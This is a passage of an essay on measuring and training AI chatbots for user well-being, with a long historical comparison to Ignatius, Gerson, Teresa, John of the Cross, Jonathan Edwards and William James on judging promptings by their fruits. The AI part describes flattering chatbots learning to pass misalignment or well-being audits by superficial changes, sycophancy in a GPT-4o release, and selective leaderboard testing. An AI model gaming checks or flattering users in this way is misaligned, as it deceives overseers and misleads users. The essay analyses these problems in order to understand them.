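A developer who trains for well-being has to decide what well-being is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It compares this to psychology, which studied illness for decades before it began to study what makes lives go well. The paper's contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

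The proposal groups theories of a good life into four families, which emphasise happiness, getting what one wants, goods such as friendship and knowledge, or the development of virtues and abilities. It would combine these instead of choosing one. That is reasonable for a research programme, but training has to rank one answer above another. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to leave her job. Staying would give her 8 out of 10 for contentment and 4 for developing her abilities, while leaving would give her 5 and 8. With equal weights, leaving scores higher, at 6.5 to 6. If contentment gets 70% of the weight, staying scores higher, at 6.8 to 5.9, and even perfect measurement wouldn't show which weights are right.

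Laukkonen and colleagues answer that users and communities should choose the goals themselves. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her act in line with her deeper goals, from a system that defines those goals for her. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism in much the same way, saying that users choose the role, see the reasons for any pushback and can overrule it. They admit that some paternalism remains, because labels and default settings still steer people.

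Consent is a good answer to the worry about an annoying or moralising coach, because the nurse can see how it treats her and switch it off. It is a weaker answer when she can't see the influence. She may agree to a coach that challenges her without realising that training has made it favour contentment over ambition, and after six months of its advice she may favour contentment too. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values. That would help her make a more informed choice between modes, though few users are likely to read such a statement.

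### Noise, privacy and people who prefer the default

Critics also object that follow-up data is noisy and that collecting it could become surveillance of users' private lives. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and ask that it be voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They reply that forgoing it isn't neutral, because companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

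This is a better defence of evaluation than of training. Surveying a few thousand volunteers after three months could reveal a large problem. Training would need outcomes for far more conversations, from the kind of users who tend to drop out of long studies.

Quick predictors of flourishing would reduce the need for follow-ups. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring whether a conversation increases someone's sense of autonomy, competence or connection, or whether the chatbot helps with a task while teaching the person to do it alone. The teaching measure looks more promising because researchers can test whether the person can do the task without the chatbot. A sense of competence is another surrogate outcome, and good early scores didn't always last in the depression megastudy.

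Another objection is that most people may prefer an agreeable chatbot, as just over half did in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. If the mode is optional, they can still have one, but the people who most need a coach may never turn the mode on.

An optional mode is also hard to evaluate, because people who choose a coach differ from those who don't. A company could invite a random half of its users to try it and compare everyone invited with everyone else. If 10% of those invited switched it on and gained 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference would be only 0.02. Detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for rare harms. A large company has enough users for this, but a university team probably couldn't recruit that many.

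Some critics think that instructions and better menus would be enough without new training. Anderson and colleagues reply that instructions will keep conflicting with a model's training for approval. That is plausible, but instructions alone made Naveed and Fain's model much more accurate under pressure. A company could therefore offer a coach now and test whether it helps before training a model on the results.

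### Auditing with a measure and training on it

A developer can use users' later regret to audit a finished chatbot, or reward the chatbot during training for reducing that regret. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why the difference matters, using an example about tests for dangerous AI that also applies to well-being. Suppose 10 of 100 chatbots give sound advice and the other 90 are flatterers. An audit that passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flatterers would pass 9 of each, so a chatbot that passes has a 50% chance of being sound.

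Now suppose the developer trains all 100 to pass. If a flatterer can pass by changing its manner slightly, training will probably produce that change, because it is easier to learn than giving good advice. All 100 then pass but only 10 are still sound, so passing is no longer evidence of soundness.

Training puts more pressure on the measure than an audit does, because it repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the score. An audit returns one result at the end, which doesn't indicate how to change the model to improve it. Choosing the best of 32 finished versions conveys at most as much information as five yes-or-no answers, since $2^5 = 32$, whereas training can use feedback from many thousands of conversations.

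*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that training on a measure may also make the system better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a chatbot which passes is sound are

$$\text{odds before the test} \times \frac{\text{share of sound chatbots that pass}}{\text{share of flatterers that pass}}$$

In MacDermott's example the odds are $\tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{0.9}{0.1} = 1$, or a 50% chance. If training on the measure made 60 of the 100 chatbots sound, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting a sound one, which is better than 50% even though the test would now be worthless. If training made only 30 sound, keeping the test for auditing would be better. The objection is correct, but a developer who has trained on its only measure can't tell which of these happened without another measure that it kept out of training.

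### Choosing between versions

If developers use a measure to choose between versions of a model, the measure isn't kept entirely out of training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Companies could test several versions and publish only the best score.

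To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical versions would on average be about 20 points above their true level.

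Testing the winner again on new users removes this kind of luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on saved versions of models trained on mathematics, choosing a version with one set of questions and judging it on another (*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*). Choosing with about 300 questions instead of 32 improved the chosen version's accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Even then, choosing by accuracy was not clearly better than keeping the last version. A well-being audit with a few hundred noisy follow-ups might do no better at picking the right chatbot.

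Testing the winner on new users doesn't help if it has really learned to raise the measure in the wrong way. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would probably have pleased a second sample of users as much as the first. The danger grows when developers build each new version from the last winner, because repeated selection becomes a slow form of training. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a measure in this way, but says this causes far fewer problems in practice than training on it directly.

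Developers can keep a well-being audit informative for longer by using it only to reject versions that fall below a fixed standard, not to rank those that pass. An outside body could also hold another measure and report on it rarely. But developers will want to fix any problem an audit reveals, and will then keep the version that passes. Each time they do, a pass becomes slightly weaker evidence that users are better off.

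## Ignatius of Loyola's rules for judging inner promptings

A devout woman feels a strong pull to leave her family's business and enter a convent. The thought fills her with joy, but she can't tell whether it comes from God, the devil or her own dislike of the business. Nobody else can hear the prompting, and she has no facts to check it against. In the sixteenth century Ignatius of Loyola, a Spanish soldier who later founded the Jesuits, wrote 22 rules for people in her position. Most of them concern what a prompting does to the person who has it.

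In 1521 a cannonball shattered Ignatius's leg, and he passed the time in bed by daydreaming. In the autobiography he dictated some thirty years later, he recalled two kinds of daydream, one about winning a lady's favour through feats of chivalry and the other about imitating the hardships of the saints. He enjoyed both while they lasted, but the first left him dry and dissatisfied afterwards, while the second left him content. He concluded that they came from different spirits. To tell the daydreams apart by rating them, he would have had to rate them shortly afterwards rather than during them.

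### Fruits and visions before Ignatius

In Matthew 7, Jesus warns against false prophets who look like sheep but are wolves inside. He says people will know them "by their fruits", because a good tree cannot bear bad fruit. A few verses later he rejects people who prophesied and worked miracles in his name but acted wickedly, so spectacular results don't count as good fruit.

That test applied to prophets, whose conduct a community could watch for years. Paul also lists a gift for "discernment of spirits" in his first letter to the Corinthians, but early Christian writers did not expect everyone to have it. Lienhard (1980), in *On "Discernment of Spirits" in the Early Church*, found that Greek commentators treated it as a gift that first-century Corinth had needed, and that the main Latin tradition reserved it for the clergy.

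Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris, tried to make the judgment more systematic. According to the historian Kathryn Edwards in *How to Deal with the Restless Dead?*, he wrote *On Distinguishing True Visions from False* in 1401 as a guide for his brother, a monk. Gerson compared a revelation to a gold coin and tested it for humility, discretion, patience, truth and charity. All of these except truth, which is mainly a property of the message, show in how the visionary behaves.

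In *On the Testing of Spirits* (1415), Gerson asked who had received the revelation, what it meant, why it had supposedly happened, whom the visionary had consulted, how she lived and where the revelation came from. Hillman explains in *Testing the Spirit of the Prophets* that Gerson first wanted to know whether the visionary was healthy and had sound judgment, because an injured brain could produce visions without any spirit. Gerson doubted that any general rule could settle particular cases infallibly, and wanted an educated clergyman to guide the process.

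Clergymen could still reach opposite conclusions from much the same signs. In the 1370s Alfonso of Jaén, who edited the visions of Bridget of Sweden, defended them with a list of seven signs. The first was humble obedience to a spiritual director, and he presented Bridget as a model of it. Gerson drew on the same tradition, and partly on Alfonso's own treatise, to question her visions. The signs were widely known by then, so a visionary or her editor could game them by presenting her life to match, which makes a reputation for humility weaker evidence.

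### Consolation and desolation

Ignatius's rules are part of his *Spiritual Exercises*, a programme of prayer that people follow with a guide for about a month. It has four stages, which he calls weeks. The first 14 rules suit the first week, when people reflect on their sins. The other eight suit the second, when they contemplate the life of Jesus and may be considering a major decision. The Jesuits of Canada's *Guidelines For Discerning Spirits* reproduces all 22 rules, which appear in paragraphs 313 to 336 of the *Exercises*.

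Ignatius defines consolation (316) as an inner movement that makes the soul burn with love of God, so that it loves everything else only for God's sake. Consolation also includes tears of sorrow for one's sins, any increase of hope, faith or charity, and joy that draws a person to heavenly things and leaves the soul at peace. Desolation (317) is the opposite. It includes darkness, agitation, an attraction to low things, and a loss of hope and love. A person in desolation feels lazy, tepid and sad, as if cut off from God.

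Buckley (1993), in *Discernment of Spirits*, sums up consolation as any movement of feeling towards God, and desolation as any movement away, so the terms do not simply mean feeling good and feeling bad. A person weeping over a wrong they have done may be in consolation, but spending a pleasant evening forgetting about it does not count. A questionnaire that asked only how calm someone was would not measure whether their feelings were moving towards God or away.

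Even so, the same feeling can come from opposite sources, depending on which way a person's life is already heading (314, 315).

| | Person going from sin to sin | Person going from good to better |
|---|---|---|
| Good spirit | Stings the conscience through reason | Gives courage, strength and quiet |
| Evil spirit | Holds out pleasures | Saddens, disquiets and raises obstacles with false reasons |

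Suppose a man who is cheating his business partner lies awake, troubled by what he is doing. Ignatius would attribute his distress to the good spirit. If the man confesses, starts to repay the money and then lies awake convinced that honesty will ruin him, Ignatius would suspect the evil spirit. He explains that a spirit that resembles the soul's disposition enters silently, as if coming home through an open door, while one that opposes it enters noisily (335). He compares the good angel's touch on an improving soul to a drop of water entering a sponge, and the evil angel's to a drop hitting a stone.

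Whether peace is evidence for or against a prompting depends on whether the person is improving or getting worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who are improving, 70% of good promptings and 30% of bad ones bring peace, and that these rates are reversed among people who are getting worse. If good and bad promptings are equally common, then by Bayes' rule, peace raises the probability that a prompting is good from 50% to 70% in the first group and lowers it to 30% in the second. If an observer thinks the person is equally likely to be in either group, the probability stays at 50%.

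### No new decisions in desolation

Ignatius tells people in desolation never to change a decision (318). They should keep to what they had resolved the day before the desolation began, or during the preceding consolation, because he says the bad spirit is now their main adviser. The advice makes sense even if there are no spirits, since a dejected person is likely to underestimate what they can do, and the dejection will probably lift.

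Ignatius advises people in desolation to pray more, examine themselves more and do some suitable penance (319). A Jesuit Institute commentary gives the example of someone whose desolation makes them withdraw. Such a person can take small steps towards helping others. Ignatius tells people in desolation to expect consolation soon (321), and people in consolation to gather strength for the desolation that will follow (323). He says desolation occurs because the person has been negligent, because God is testing them, or because God is teaching them that consolation is a gift (322), so feeling wretched after a decision doesn't prove that it was wrong.

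A weakness of the rule is that it favours the person's most recent decision. Someone who made a reckless promise while elated must keep it just when they begin to have second thoughts. Ignatius's later rules only partly address this problem.

### Telling an experienced person

Ignatius compares the evil spirit to a seducer who begs a daughter not to tell her father, or a wife not to tell her husband (326). The seducer knows his plan will fail if she speaks. Ignatius therefore advises a person who feels urged to keep a prompting secret to reveal it to a good confessor or to someone else who knows the spirit's deceptions.

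The idea was over a thousand years old. Buckley quotes the monk John Cassian, who wrote that a wrong thought "is enfeebled at the moment that it is discovered". Cassian also tells of a monk who had lived strictly in the desert for fifty years but preferred his own judgment to his elders' advice. He threw himself down a well because he believed that an angel had told him to and that his virtue would protect him. The other monks pulled him out, but he died still convinced that the angel was real. He felt no regret that could have warned others, and neither did the Claude users who went on approving of advice that had confirmed their delusions.

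Modesty can be a good reason to keep a religious experience private. But in a letter to the nun Teresa Rejadell, published as *Ignatius on the Discernment of Spirits (1536)*, Ignatius describes how the enemy persuades humble people that it would be vain to mention anything good they have received from God, so that the wish for secrecy feels like a virtue.

García Domínguez argues in *«Que todas mis intenciones, acciones y operaciones sean puramente ordenadas»* that Ignatius and modern depth psychology agree here, and that only an outside view can guarantee that self-deception does not distort the choice. An outside view helps, but it cannot guarantee this, because a confessor mostly hears one person's account and has prejudices of his own. Gerson, for example, thought all teaching by women was suspect, so a woman who brought him a vision did not get a neutral second opinion.

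### When a consoling thought goes wrong

The second set of rules is for people who are trying to live well and would no longer fall for an obvious temptation. Ignatius warns them that both the good and the evil angel can console a soul, the good one to help it grow and the evil one to draw it eventually into wickedness (331), so they can no longer tell the two apart by joy alone.

He makes one exception, for consolation "without preceding cause", meaning consolation that none of the person's earlier perceptions or thoughts could have brought about. He says only God can give it (330). The exception is hard to apply, because people easily overlook what set off a feeling. The Jesuit Institute points out that modern psychology attributes thoughts of unknown origin to the unconscious, whereas Ignatius's contemporaries attributed them to spirits.

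In all other cases the evil angel may begin with good and holy thoughts that suit a devout person, and only gradually lead the person towards his own ends (332). Ignatius experienced this himself. When he took up Latin in his thirties, spiritual insights kept coming to him whenever he tried to memorise grammar. He noticed they were more vivid than anything he experienced at prayer or Mass, and decided they were a temptation to neglect his studies. He told his teacher, promised to attend every lesson for two years, and reports that the distraction never came back.

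Ignatius therefore tells people to examine the whole course of their thoughts (333). If the beginning, middle and end are all good, the prompting comes from the good angel. It comes from the evil angel if it leads to something bad or distracting, to something "less good than what the soul had previously proposed to do", or to the loss of the person's earlier peace. An invented example shows why the whole course matters. Ana, a devout schoolteacher, decides in January to pray every morning.

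| Month | Resolution | Sleep | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Half an hour of prayer before work | 7½ hours | She is calmer and more patient with her pupils |
| February | An evening visit to a sick neighbour as well | 6½ hours | She is happy, but sees less of her friends |
| March | Prayer at three every morning, and no supper | 5 hours | She is proud of her stamina and snaps at her pupils |
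| April | A second hour at night, because prayer has become dry | 4 hours | She can barely pray or teach, and has stopped visiting the neighbour |

Each step adds something Ana considers good, and none looks disastrous compared with the one before. But by April she is doing less good than she set out to do in January, and she has lost her peace. Once a person has recognised the enemy by his "serpent's tail", Ignatius advises reviewing the steps that led there, to recognise the pattern next time (334).

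Suppose Ana woke at three one night in March, prayed with extraordinary joy and promised to do the same every night. Ignatius would have her separate the joy from the promise (336). Even if the joy came directly from God, she made the promise afterwards, while her soul was still warm. Resolutions formed then may come from the person's own habits and reasoning, or from the good or evil spirit, and need careful examination before anyone acts on them. In his letter to Rejadell, Ignatius says that people often go astray this way, because the enemy uses their lingering joy to get them to add to what God has given.

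Ana's case also shows that the rules can conflict. In April she is in desolation, so she shouldn't change her resolutions (318), and the evil spirit uses sadness and obstacles to attack people who are doing well (315). If she followed those two rules, she might carry on until she collapsed. The rule about the end of a prompting (333) implies that she should stop. She can't tell from her feelings which rule applies, but she can tell from her neglect of her pupils and neighbour. An experienced person would probably notice this neglect sooner than she would, and could direct her back to her January resolution. Gerson described a real and more extreme case, a woman of Arras who starved herself because she believed that God had commanded it.

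Ana might have been worn out in April because of a difficult class or an illness, and blamed her prayers unfairly. Retracing the steps offers some protection against this mistake, since it reveals her lost sleep as a plausible cause, but it can't show how she would have felt without the vigils.

### Teresa of Avila and John of the Cross

Teresa of Avila, a Spanish Carmelite nun, often heard inner words, called locutions, that she believed came from God. In *The Interior Castle* (1577) she gives three signs of a true locution. The surest is that the words bring about what they say. For example, a distressed person whom nobody could comfort hears "Be not troubled" and is immediately calm. The second sign is that the words leave the person with a great quiet and a readiness to praise God. The third is that they stay in the memory for a very long time, along with a certainty that they will come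 true, even when events seem to make that impossible.

Some of these signs are better evidence than others. Sudden relief after hours of ordinary comforting have failed is at least surprising, though it does not reveal the source. Lasting certainty is much weaker evidence, because delusions can also last and survive contradiction. Teresa knew that illness could imitate spiritual experience. Hillman reports that she expected prioresses to learn to recognise the imaginings of nuns with melancholy, and realised that these could deceive confessors too. Teresa also insisted that nobody should act on a locution about a serious matter without consulting a learned confessor.

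John of the Cross, a younger Carmelite who helped Teresa reform their order, gave nearly the opposite advice. In *The Ascent of Mount Carmel*, he tells people not to rely on visions and locutions, or even to try to find out which ones are good. He argues that turning away from them is never the worse choice, because an experience from God does its good at once, before the person can accept or refuse it, and turning away from one that comes from the devil prevents harm.

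The argument works for comfort or strength, which a person can receive in an instant, but less well for an instruction. If God really told the woman from the opening example to enter a convent, the words would achieve little unless she went. John would reply that she has reason, the gospel and human advice to guide her, and that people misunderstand even true revelations. He was appalled by how readily some people mistook their own thoughts in prayer for God's answers. He makes an exception for words that instantly bring about what they say, such as "Be good" spoken to a soul that then becomes good, because these leave nothing to decide.

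That exception closely resembles Teresa's first sign, so Teresa and John disagree mainly about whether it is worse to trust a false message, as people who follow her signs sometimes will, or to ignore a true one, as people who follow his advice sometimes will. John's advice also has the advantage that there is little point in faking signs nobody relies on.

### What effects were not allowed to decide

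None of these writers let effects override Church teaching. Ignatius told Rejadell that even an irresistible impression from God must agree with the commandments, the Church's precepts and obedience to one's superiors. In paragraph 170 of the *Exercises*, he limits the choice to things that are good or neutral in themselves and that the Church permits. Lienhard cites the Jesuit scholar John Futrell, who similarly describes Ignatian discernment as choosing among morally good actions. People therefore had to check the content of each option first, and could use effects only to choose among the options that passed. The Church also checked the content of Ignatius's own book. According to the 1914 English edition, *The Spiritual Exercises of St. Ignatius of Loyola*, censors in Rome received two Latin translations. Jonathan Edwards's signs of a true revival and the Catholic Church's procedures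 for reported apparitions also combine effects with doctrine.

The content check protects people from acting on a joyful impulse to do something plainly wrong. But a prompting to defy one's superiors will normally fail the check, even if the superiors are mistaken. In 1431 a church court in English-held Rouen condemned Joan of Arc, who said that heavenly voices had sent her to fight the English. In 1456, after the French had won the war, another church court under different authorities annulled the verdict on the same voices.

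### Must one already know what is good?

Ana could recognise that her prompting led to a bad end only because she already knew she should not neglect her pupils. The method seems circular if people must know which ends are good before they can judge a prompting by its end.

Buckley agrees that the deed must be judged before the feeling. He argues that someone may feel at peace in fornication or in loyalty to a faction, but this peace proves nothing, because whether the feeling is healthy depends on the moral quality of the deed. Love, joy and peace indicate the influence of the Spirit only in a life that is already in good order.

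For Ana, that isn't a vicious circle, because she can know which outcomes are good or bad without knowing what a prompting will lead to, and examining its course can reveal that. She knew all along that exhaustion and neglect were bad, but not that praying at three in the morning would lead to them. The doctors in the CAST heart trial knew that survival was good but still had to find out which drugs killed people.

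The objection is more serious for the woman who is thinking of entering a convent. The Church approves of both her options, so the content check does not favor either, and Ignatius allows her to decide from her experience of consolation and desolation. She needs a reason to believe that these feelings indicate the better choice. Her history could give her one if she has noted, as Ignatius advises, which feelings came before good outcomes and which came before bad ones. But she has probably never made another choice of this size, and she will live only one of the two lives. If she is at peace after ten years in the convent, she may have chosen well, or she may have learned there to want that life.

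## Jonathan Edwards on the signs of a true revival

Ignatius wrote his rules for one person working with an experienced guide, but in the early 1740s Protestant ministers in New England had to judge thousands of people at once. People who came to hear travelling preachers such as the Englishman George Whitefield wept, shrieked, fainted or went into convulsions, and many said afterwards that God had changed them. The ministers disagreed about whether this was the work of God, the devil or plain excitement.

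### The case for and against the revivals

William Cooper, a Boston minister, set out the evidence of the revival's supporters in his preface to the 1741 printing of *The Distinguishing Marks*, by his fellow minister Jonathan Edwards. He reported that drunkards had become temperate, people went less often to taverns and dancing schools, and some young women had given up their finery. Cooper wrote that these changes appeared "to be abiding", as far as there had been time to observe them.

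Edwards was writing about a year after Whitefield first preached in Boston. He gave no figures for the reformed drunkards, and he couldn't know how many would have sobered up anyway. He also argued that hostility to the revival was another mark in its favour, because the world always opposes God's work. Neither welcome nor hostility is much of a test of a revival if both count in its favour.

Charles Chauncy, of Boston's First Church, became the best-known critic of the revival. In *Enthusiasm Described and Caution'd Against* (1742), he warned that people were mistaking their own heated imaginations for the voice of God. His *Seasonable Thoughts on the State of Religion in New-England* (1743) collected reports of screaming during services, uneducated men appointing themselves preachers, and converts declaring their own ministers unconverted. He wanted people to follow "an enlightened mind,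 and not raised affections", meaning reason rather than strong feeling.

Chauncy and Cooper both judged the revivals partly by their effects, but they looked at different effects. Both could have been right, since a revival can empty a town's taverns and also split its church. Even supporters could see some of the damage. In March 1743 the preacher James Davenport had his followers in New London burn religious books he considered corrupt. He recanted the next year and said a false spirit had misled him.

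### Nine objections that Edwards rejected

Edwards was the minister of Northampton, in western Massachusetts, and had led an earlier revival there in 1734 and 1735. He defended the new ones in a sermon at New Haven in September 1741, which he expanded into *The Distinguishing Marks of a Work of the Spirit of God*. It begins with nine features of the revivals that, he says, do not show that God was absent:

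- They were unusual.
- They had strong effects on people's bodies.
- They caused a great stir.
- They filled people's imaginations, sometimes with visions.
- They spread by example.
- Some of the people involved behaved imprudently.
- Errors and delusions accompanied them.
- Some apparent converts later fell into heresy or scandal.
- Preachers relied heavily on the terrors of hell.

Edwards says that the bodily effects prove nothing either way. Someone hanging over a pit of flames by a weak thread would cry out, so a person who really grasped the danger of hell might too. But Quakers also used to tremble, and Edwards considered them deluded.

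In most of his other points, Edwards only answers critics. For example, he argues that a few false converts don't discredit the rest, since Judas lived among the disciples without arousing suspicion. That is a fair reply if five converts in a hundred fall away, but if 95 do, it would be reasonable to doubt the remaining five. Edwards never says what proportion would have changed his mind.

### Five marks that a deceiver would avoid

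Edwards took five positive signs of a true revival from the fourth chapter of the first letter of John, which tells Christians to "try the spirits". The spirit at work raises people's esteem for Jesus as the Son of God and their saviour, turns them against sin and worldly desires, increases their regard for the Bible, convinces them of truths such as the shortness of life, and makes them love God and other people.

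Edwards argues that the devil would not produce the first four effects even if he could, because they would damage his own cause, and that he cannot produce real love and humility, because he has neither. More generally, an effect is good evidence if a deceiver could not produce it or would defeat his own purpose by producing it. Calm is poor evidence by this standard, because a flatterer can easily produce it and benefits from doing so.

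Edwards considers the objection that the devil might awaken someone's conscience to make them falsely believe that God had saved them. He replies that people terrified by their own guilt are the hardest to satisfy with false comfort. This is doubtful, because frightened people often seize on the first reassurance they hear. His reply also overlooks a deceiver who first does some good to win trust, as Ignatius expected the evil angel to do.

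An awakened conscience can also do great harm. In 1735 Edwards's uncle, Joseph Hawley, despaired of his soul and cut his throat. Edwards reported that many others then felt an urge to do the same. He blamed Satan and Hawley's melancholy, but the revival's preaching may well have made the despair worse. In 1741 he wrote that of the hundreds or perhaps thousands of people he had lately known to suffer such agonies, none had permanently lost their reason. Even with no cases among 1,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330, by the rule of three.

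Three of the five marks concern what people believe about Jesus, the Bible and the truth, so applying them requires checking the content of those beliefs. Edwards says Quakers fail the first mark because they exalt an inner light and depend less on the Jesus who lived in Palestine. A Quaker would reject that verdict. The marks could show whether converts were moving towards doctrines Edwards already held, but not whether those doctrines were true.

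Edwards was more careful about gathering evidence. He complained that many doubters had observed only two or three cases. He pointed out that a few friends might agree to put on a show, but people of all ages in distant towns could hardly do so. He also thought a claim to have grown more concerned about religion was safer to believe than a claim to be saved. The first only required people to notice a change in themselves. However, people who never conspired can still make the same mistake if they have all heard the same preachers describe what a convert should feel.

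### Why Edwards became more willing to wait

In 1741 Edwards was impatient with ministers who wanted to see how the converts turned out. He compared anyone who waited for a revival without scandals to a fool who waits at a riverside for all the water to run by. He said such people would miss the revival's benefits, and that time probably wouldn't settle their doubts, because he expected more converts to fall away.

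Waiting can mean missing a brief opportunity. But Edwards had explained away bad results in advance, so if converts fell away, he could say that he had expected it.

Many converts did fall away, and Edwards's writing became more cautious. *A Treatise Concerning Religious Affections* (1746), whose title refers to strong movements of the heart such as love, joy and fear, compares converts during a revival to blossoms in spring. All of the blossoms look and smell promising, but many come to nothing, and only the ripe fruit shows which were sound. In 1737 Edwards had estimated that more than 300 people in Northampton had been converted within half a year, but in 1751 he wrote to a Scottish minister that there had been fewer true converts "than was then imagined". His congregation had dismissed him the year before, after he tried to restrict communion to people who could credibly profess their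 faith.

The two books address different questions, so they do not flatly contradict each other. In the first, Edwards asks whether God was at work in the revivals as a whole, and he allows that many of the people affected might not be saved. In the second, he asks how to recognise a person whom God has really changed. A movement can do much good even if most of its members relapse. Even so, in 1741 Edwards called love towards God and other people the highest kind of evidence, and five years later he listed an appearance of love among the signs that prove nothing.

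An example with invented numbers shows why the timing of the check matters. Of 100 people who say God has changed them, 40 are right. After a month, 95% of those 40 are living better than before, but so are 80% of the other 60, because the excitement hasn't worn off. After five years, 90% of the 40 are living better than before, compared with 20% of the 60.

| Time of observation | Truly changed and living better | Others living better | Chance that someone living better has truly changed |
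|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| Five years | 36 | 12 | 75% |

A month of good conduct barely improves on the 40% one could have assumed at the start. Five years is much better evidence, but still misleading in a quarter of cases.

### The signs that people could counterfeit

*Religious Affections* lists twelve signs that do not show whether someone's affections come from God. Most of the nine points in the earlier book answered the revival's critics, but many of these twelve were things that converts and their admirers cited with pride. Several, including the five in this table, concern effects that an observer could see or hear about.

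| Unreliable sign | Edwards's reason |
|---|---|
| Very strong feeling | The crowds who welcomed Jesus to Jerusalem soon called for his death |
| Fluent and constant talk about religion | A tree with too many leaves seldom bears much fruit |
| An appearance of love | People counterfeit what is precious, so there are false diamonds but no false common stones |
| Great confidence of being saved | The Pharisees were confident too, and self-deceived people lack the caution that makes true believers doubt |
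| Praise from devout people | Even King David trusted Ahithophel, an adviser who later betrayed him |

The remark about diamonds anticipates the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Once a community treats love as the best sign of grace, its members have a reason to display love, and some will convince themselves as well as others that they have grace.

Edwards also explains how people can counterfeit an experience without meaning to. New England ministers expected conversion to follow a set order, with terror at one's sins first and comfort afterwards. Edwards had often watched people fit their memories to this scheme. Their experience was a jumble at first, but they picked out the parts that resembled the expected steps and retold them until those parts stood out and the rest faded. Their accounts agreed closely only because they had all learned the same story. This undermines Cooper's 1741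 argument that the uniformity of reports from different towns was remarkable evidence for the revival.

### The reliable signs and the cost of good conduct

The first five of the twelve reliable signs mostly concern where the affections come from and what they rest on, such as a love of God for his own excellence instead of for what he can give. They are little use to an observer, because someone who loves God only for the promise of heaven may say exactly the same words. The later signs are easier to see:

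- Humility, the sixth sign, goes deeper than giving things up. Edwards says that many hermits renounced wealth and pleasure but remained proud of their own righteousness, and so "sold one lust to feed another".
- The seventh is a change of nature. It has to last, although Edwards allows that old weaknesses remain. A drunkard's temper or appetite may still trouble him after conversion but should no longer rule him.
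- The tenth is balance. Some people grieve loudly over their neighbours' souls but ignore their hunger. Edwards remarks that the grief costs them nothing, while to relieve the hunger "they must part with money out of their pockets".
- The eleventh is a growing appetite for holiness. People who are mistaken about their conversion tend to relax once they feel safe, because safety was what they wanted.
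- The twelfth is Christian practice, which means how a person actually lives.

Edwards treats practice as the chief sign. His chapter on it, *Gracious and holy affections have their exercise and fruit in Christian practice*, takes up 80 pages in the edition that The Gospel Coalition's *An Overview of the Religious Affections* follows, more than the previous six signs together. Edwards sets three requirements. A person's whole conduct must follow Christian rules, this must be the main business of their life, and they must persist in it until they die.

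An abridged edition of the *Treatise on Religious Affections* lists five reasons for giving practice this rank. Actions show the heart's real intent, they are the best test of sincerity, they bring grace to completion, the Bible treats them as the main evidence, and God will judge people by them. The first two reasons also make sense to someone who doesn't share Edwards's theology. A merchant can praise honesty every Sunday without losing any money. If he discovers that he has overcharged a customer who will never notice, he has to choose whether to return the money, and his choice reveals whether he values it more than honesty. Edwards says such trials test a person's faith as a furnace tests gold.

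Conduct is harder to fake when it requires sacrifice and continues for a long time. Someone who only wants a good name might repay one customer in public, but would have less reason to bear the expense of repaying everybody for twenty years, especially in private. But sacrifice can also bring rewards. The hermits gained admiration, and a convert who gives away a fortune may gain a following. The best evidence is therefore conduct that continues when it requires sacrifice and earns no admiration.

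### Why nobody can be certain about another person

Edwards also wanted people to judge themselves by their conduct. According to one of his headings, practice is "much to be preferred" to a person's memory of their first convictions and comforts. A woman who remembers a night of overwhelming joy but has treated her servants badly ever since should give more weight to how she has treated them.

She does have some evidence that others lack. Edwards counts the intention behind an act as part of the practice that is evidence to oneself, and a neighbour can only infer that intention. Two men may visit the sick every week for thirty years, one out of love and the other out of fear of what people would say if he stopped, and their neighbours would see no difference.

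Edwards had already opposed confident verdicts on other people in 1741, when some of the revival's supporters were denouncing fellow Christians as hypocrites. He argued that only God can see the heart, and that separating true believers from false ones should be left to the last judgment. "I am less charitable, and less uncharitable than once I was," he wrote. He had learned from experience that wicked people could imitate piety in more ways than he had thought, and that good people could look worse than they were.

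Churches could still admit or discipline members based on their visible behaviour, without claiming to know who was saved. Edwards says Jesus set this example for church leaders by treating Judas as a disciple until Judas's conduct exposed him.

### William James drops the question of origin

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American psychologist and philosopher William James quoted Edwards on practice with approval. James wanted to judge religious experiences by their fruits rather than their roots. He was arguing against both doctors who dismissed Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic seizure and believers who thought a supernatural origin guaranteed a vision's worth. He wrote that the health of Teresa of Avila's nervous system made no difference to the worth of her theology.

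Edwards used the fruits of a religious experience to judge whether it came from God, and divine origin is itself the first of his reliable signs. James, however, thought good fruits made an experience valuable even if it had a natural cause.

William James proposed three criteria for judging religious experiences. "Immediate luminousness" is how convincing an experience feels to the person who has it. "Philosophical reasonableness" is how well it fits with everything else one has good reason to believe, and "moral helpfulness" is what it does for a person's life. The first is close to the confidence that Edwards distrusted, and James agreed that it was not enough. One of his examples was Margaret Mary Alacoque, a seventeenth-century French nun whose visions of Christ's love absorbed her so completely that she was of little use in the convent's infirmary or kitchen. James thought her good-natured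 but saw little good come of her visions.

James also made a comparison that Cooper had not, between converts and everyone else. If conversion turned people into a different kind of being, as Edwards believed, converts as a group should stand out. James thought that they did not, and that some people who had never been converted lived better than some who had. He offered this as an everyday observation, without data. Even if he was right, conversion might have improved people who had started out worse than average, so a fair test would compare converts with people who started out similar but were never converted.

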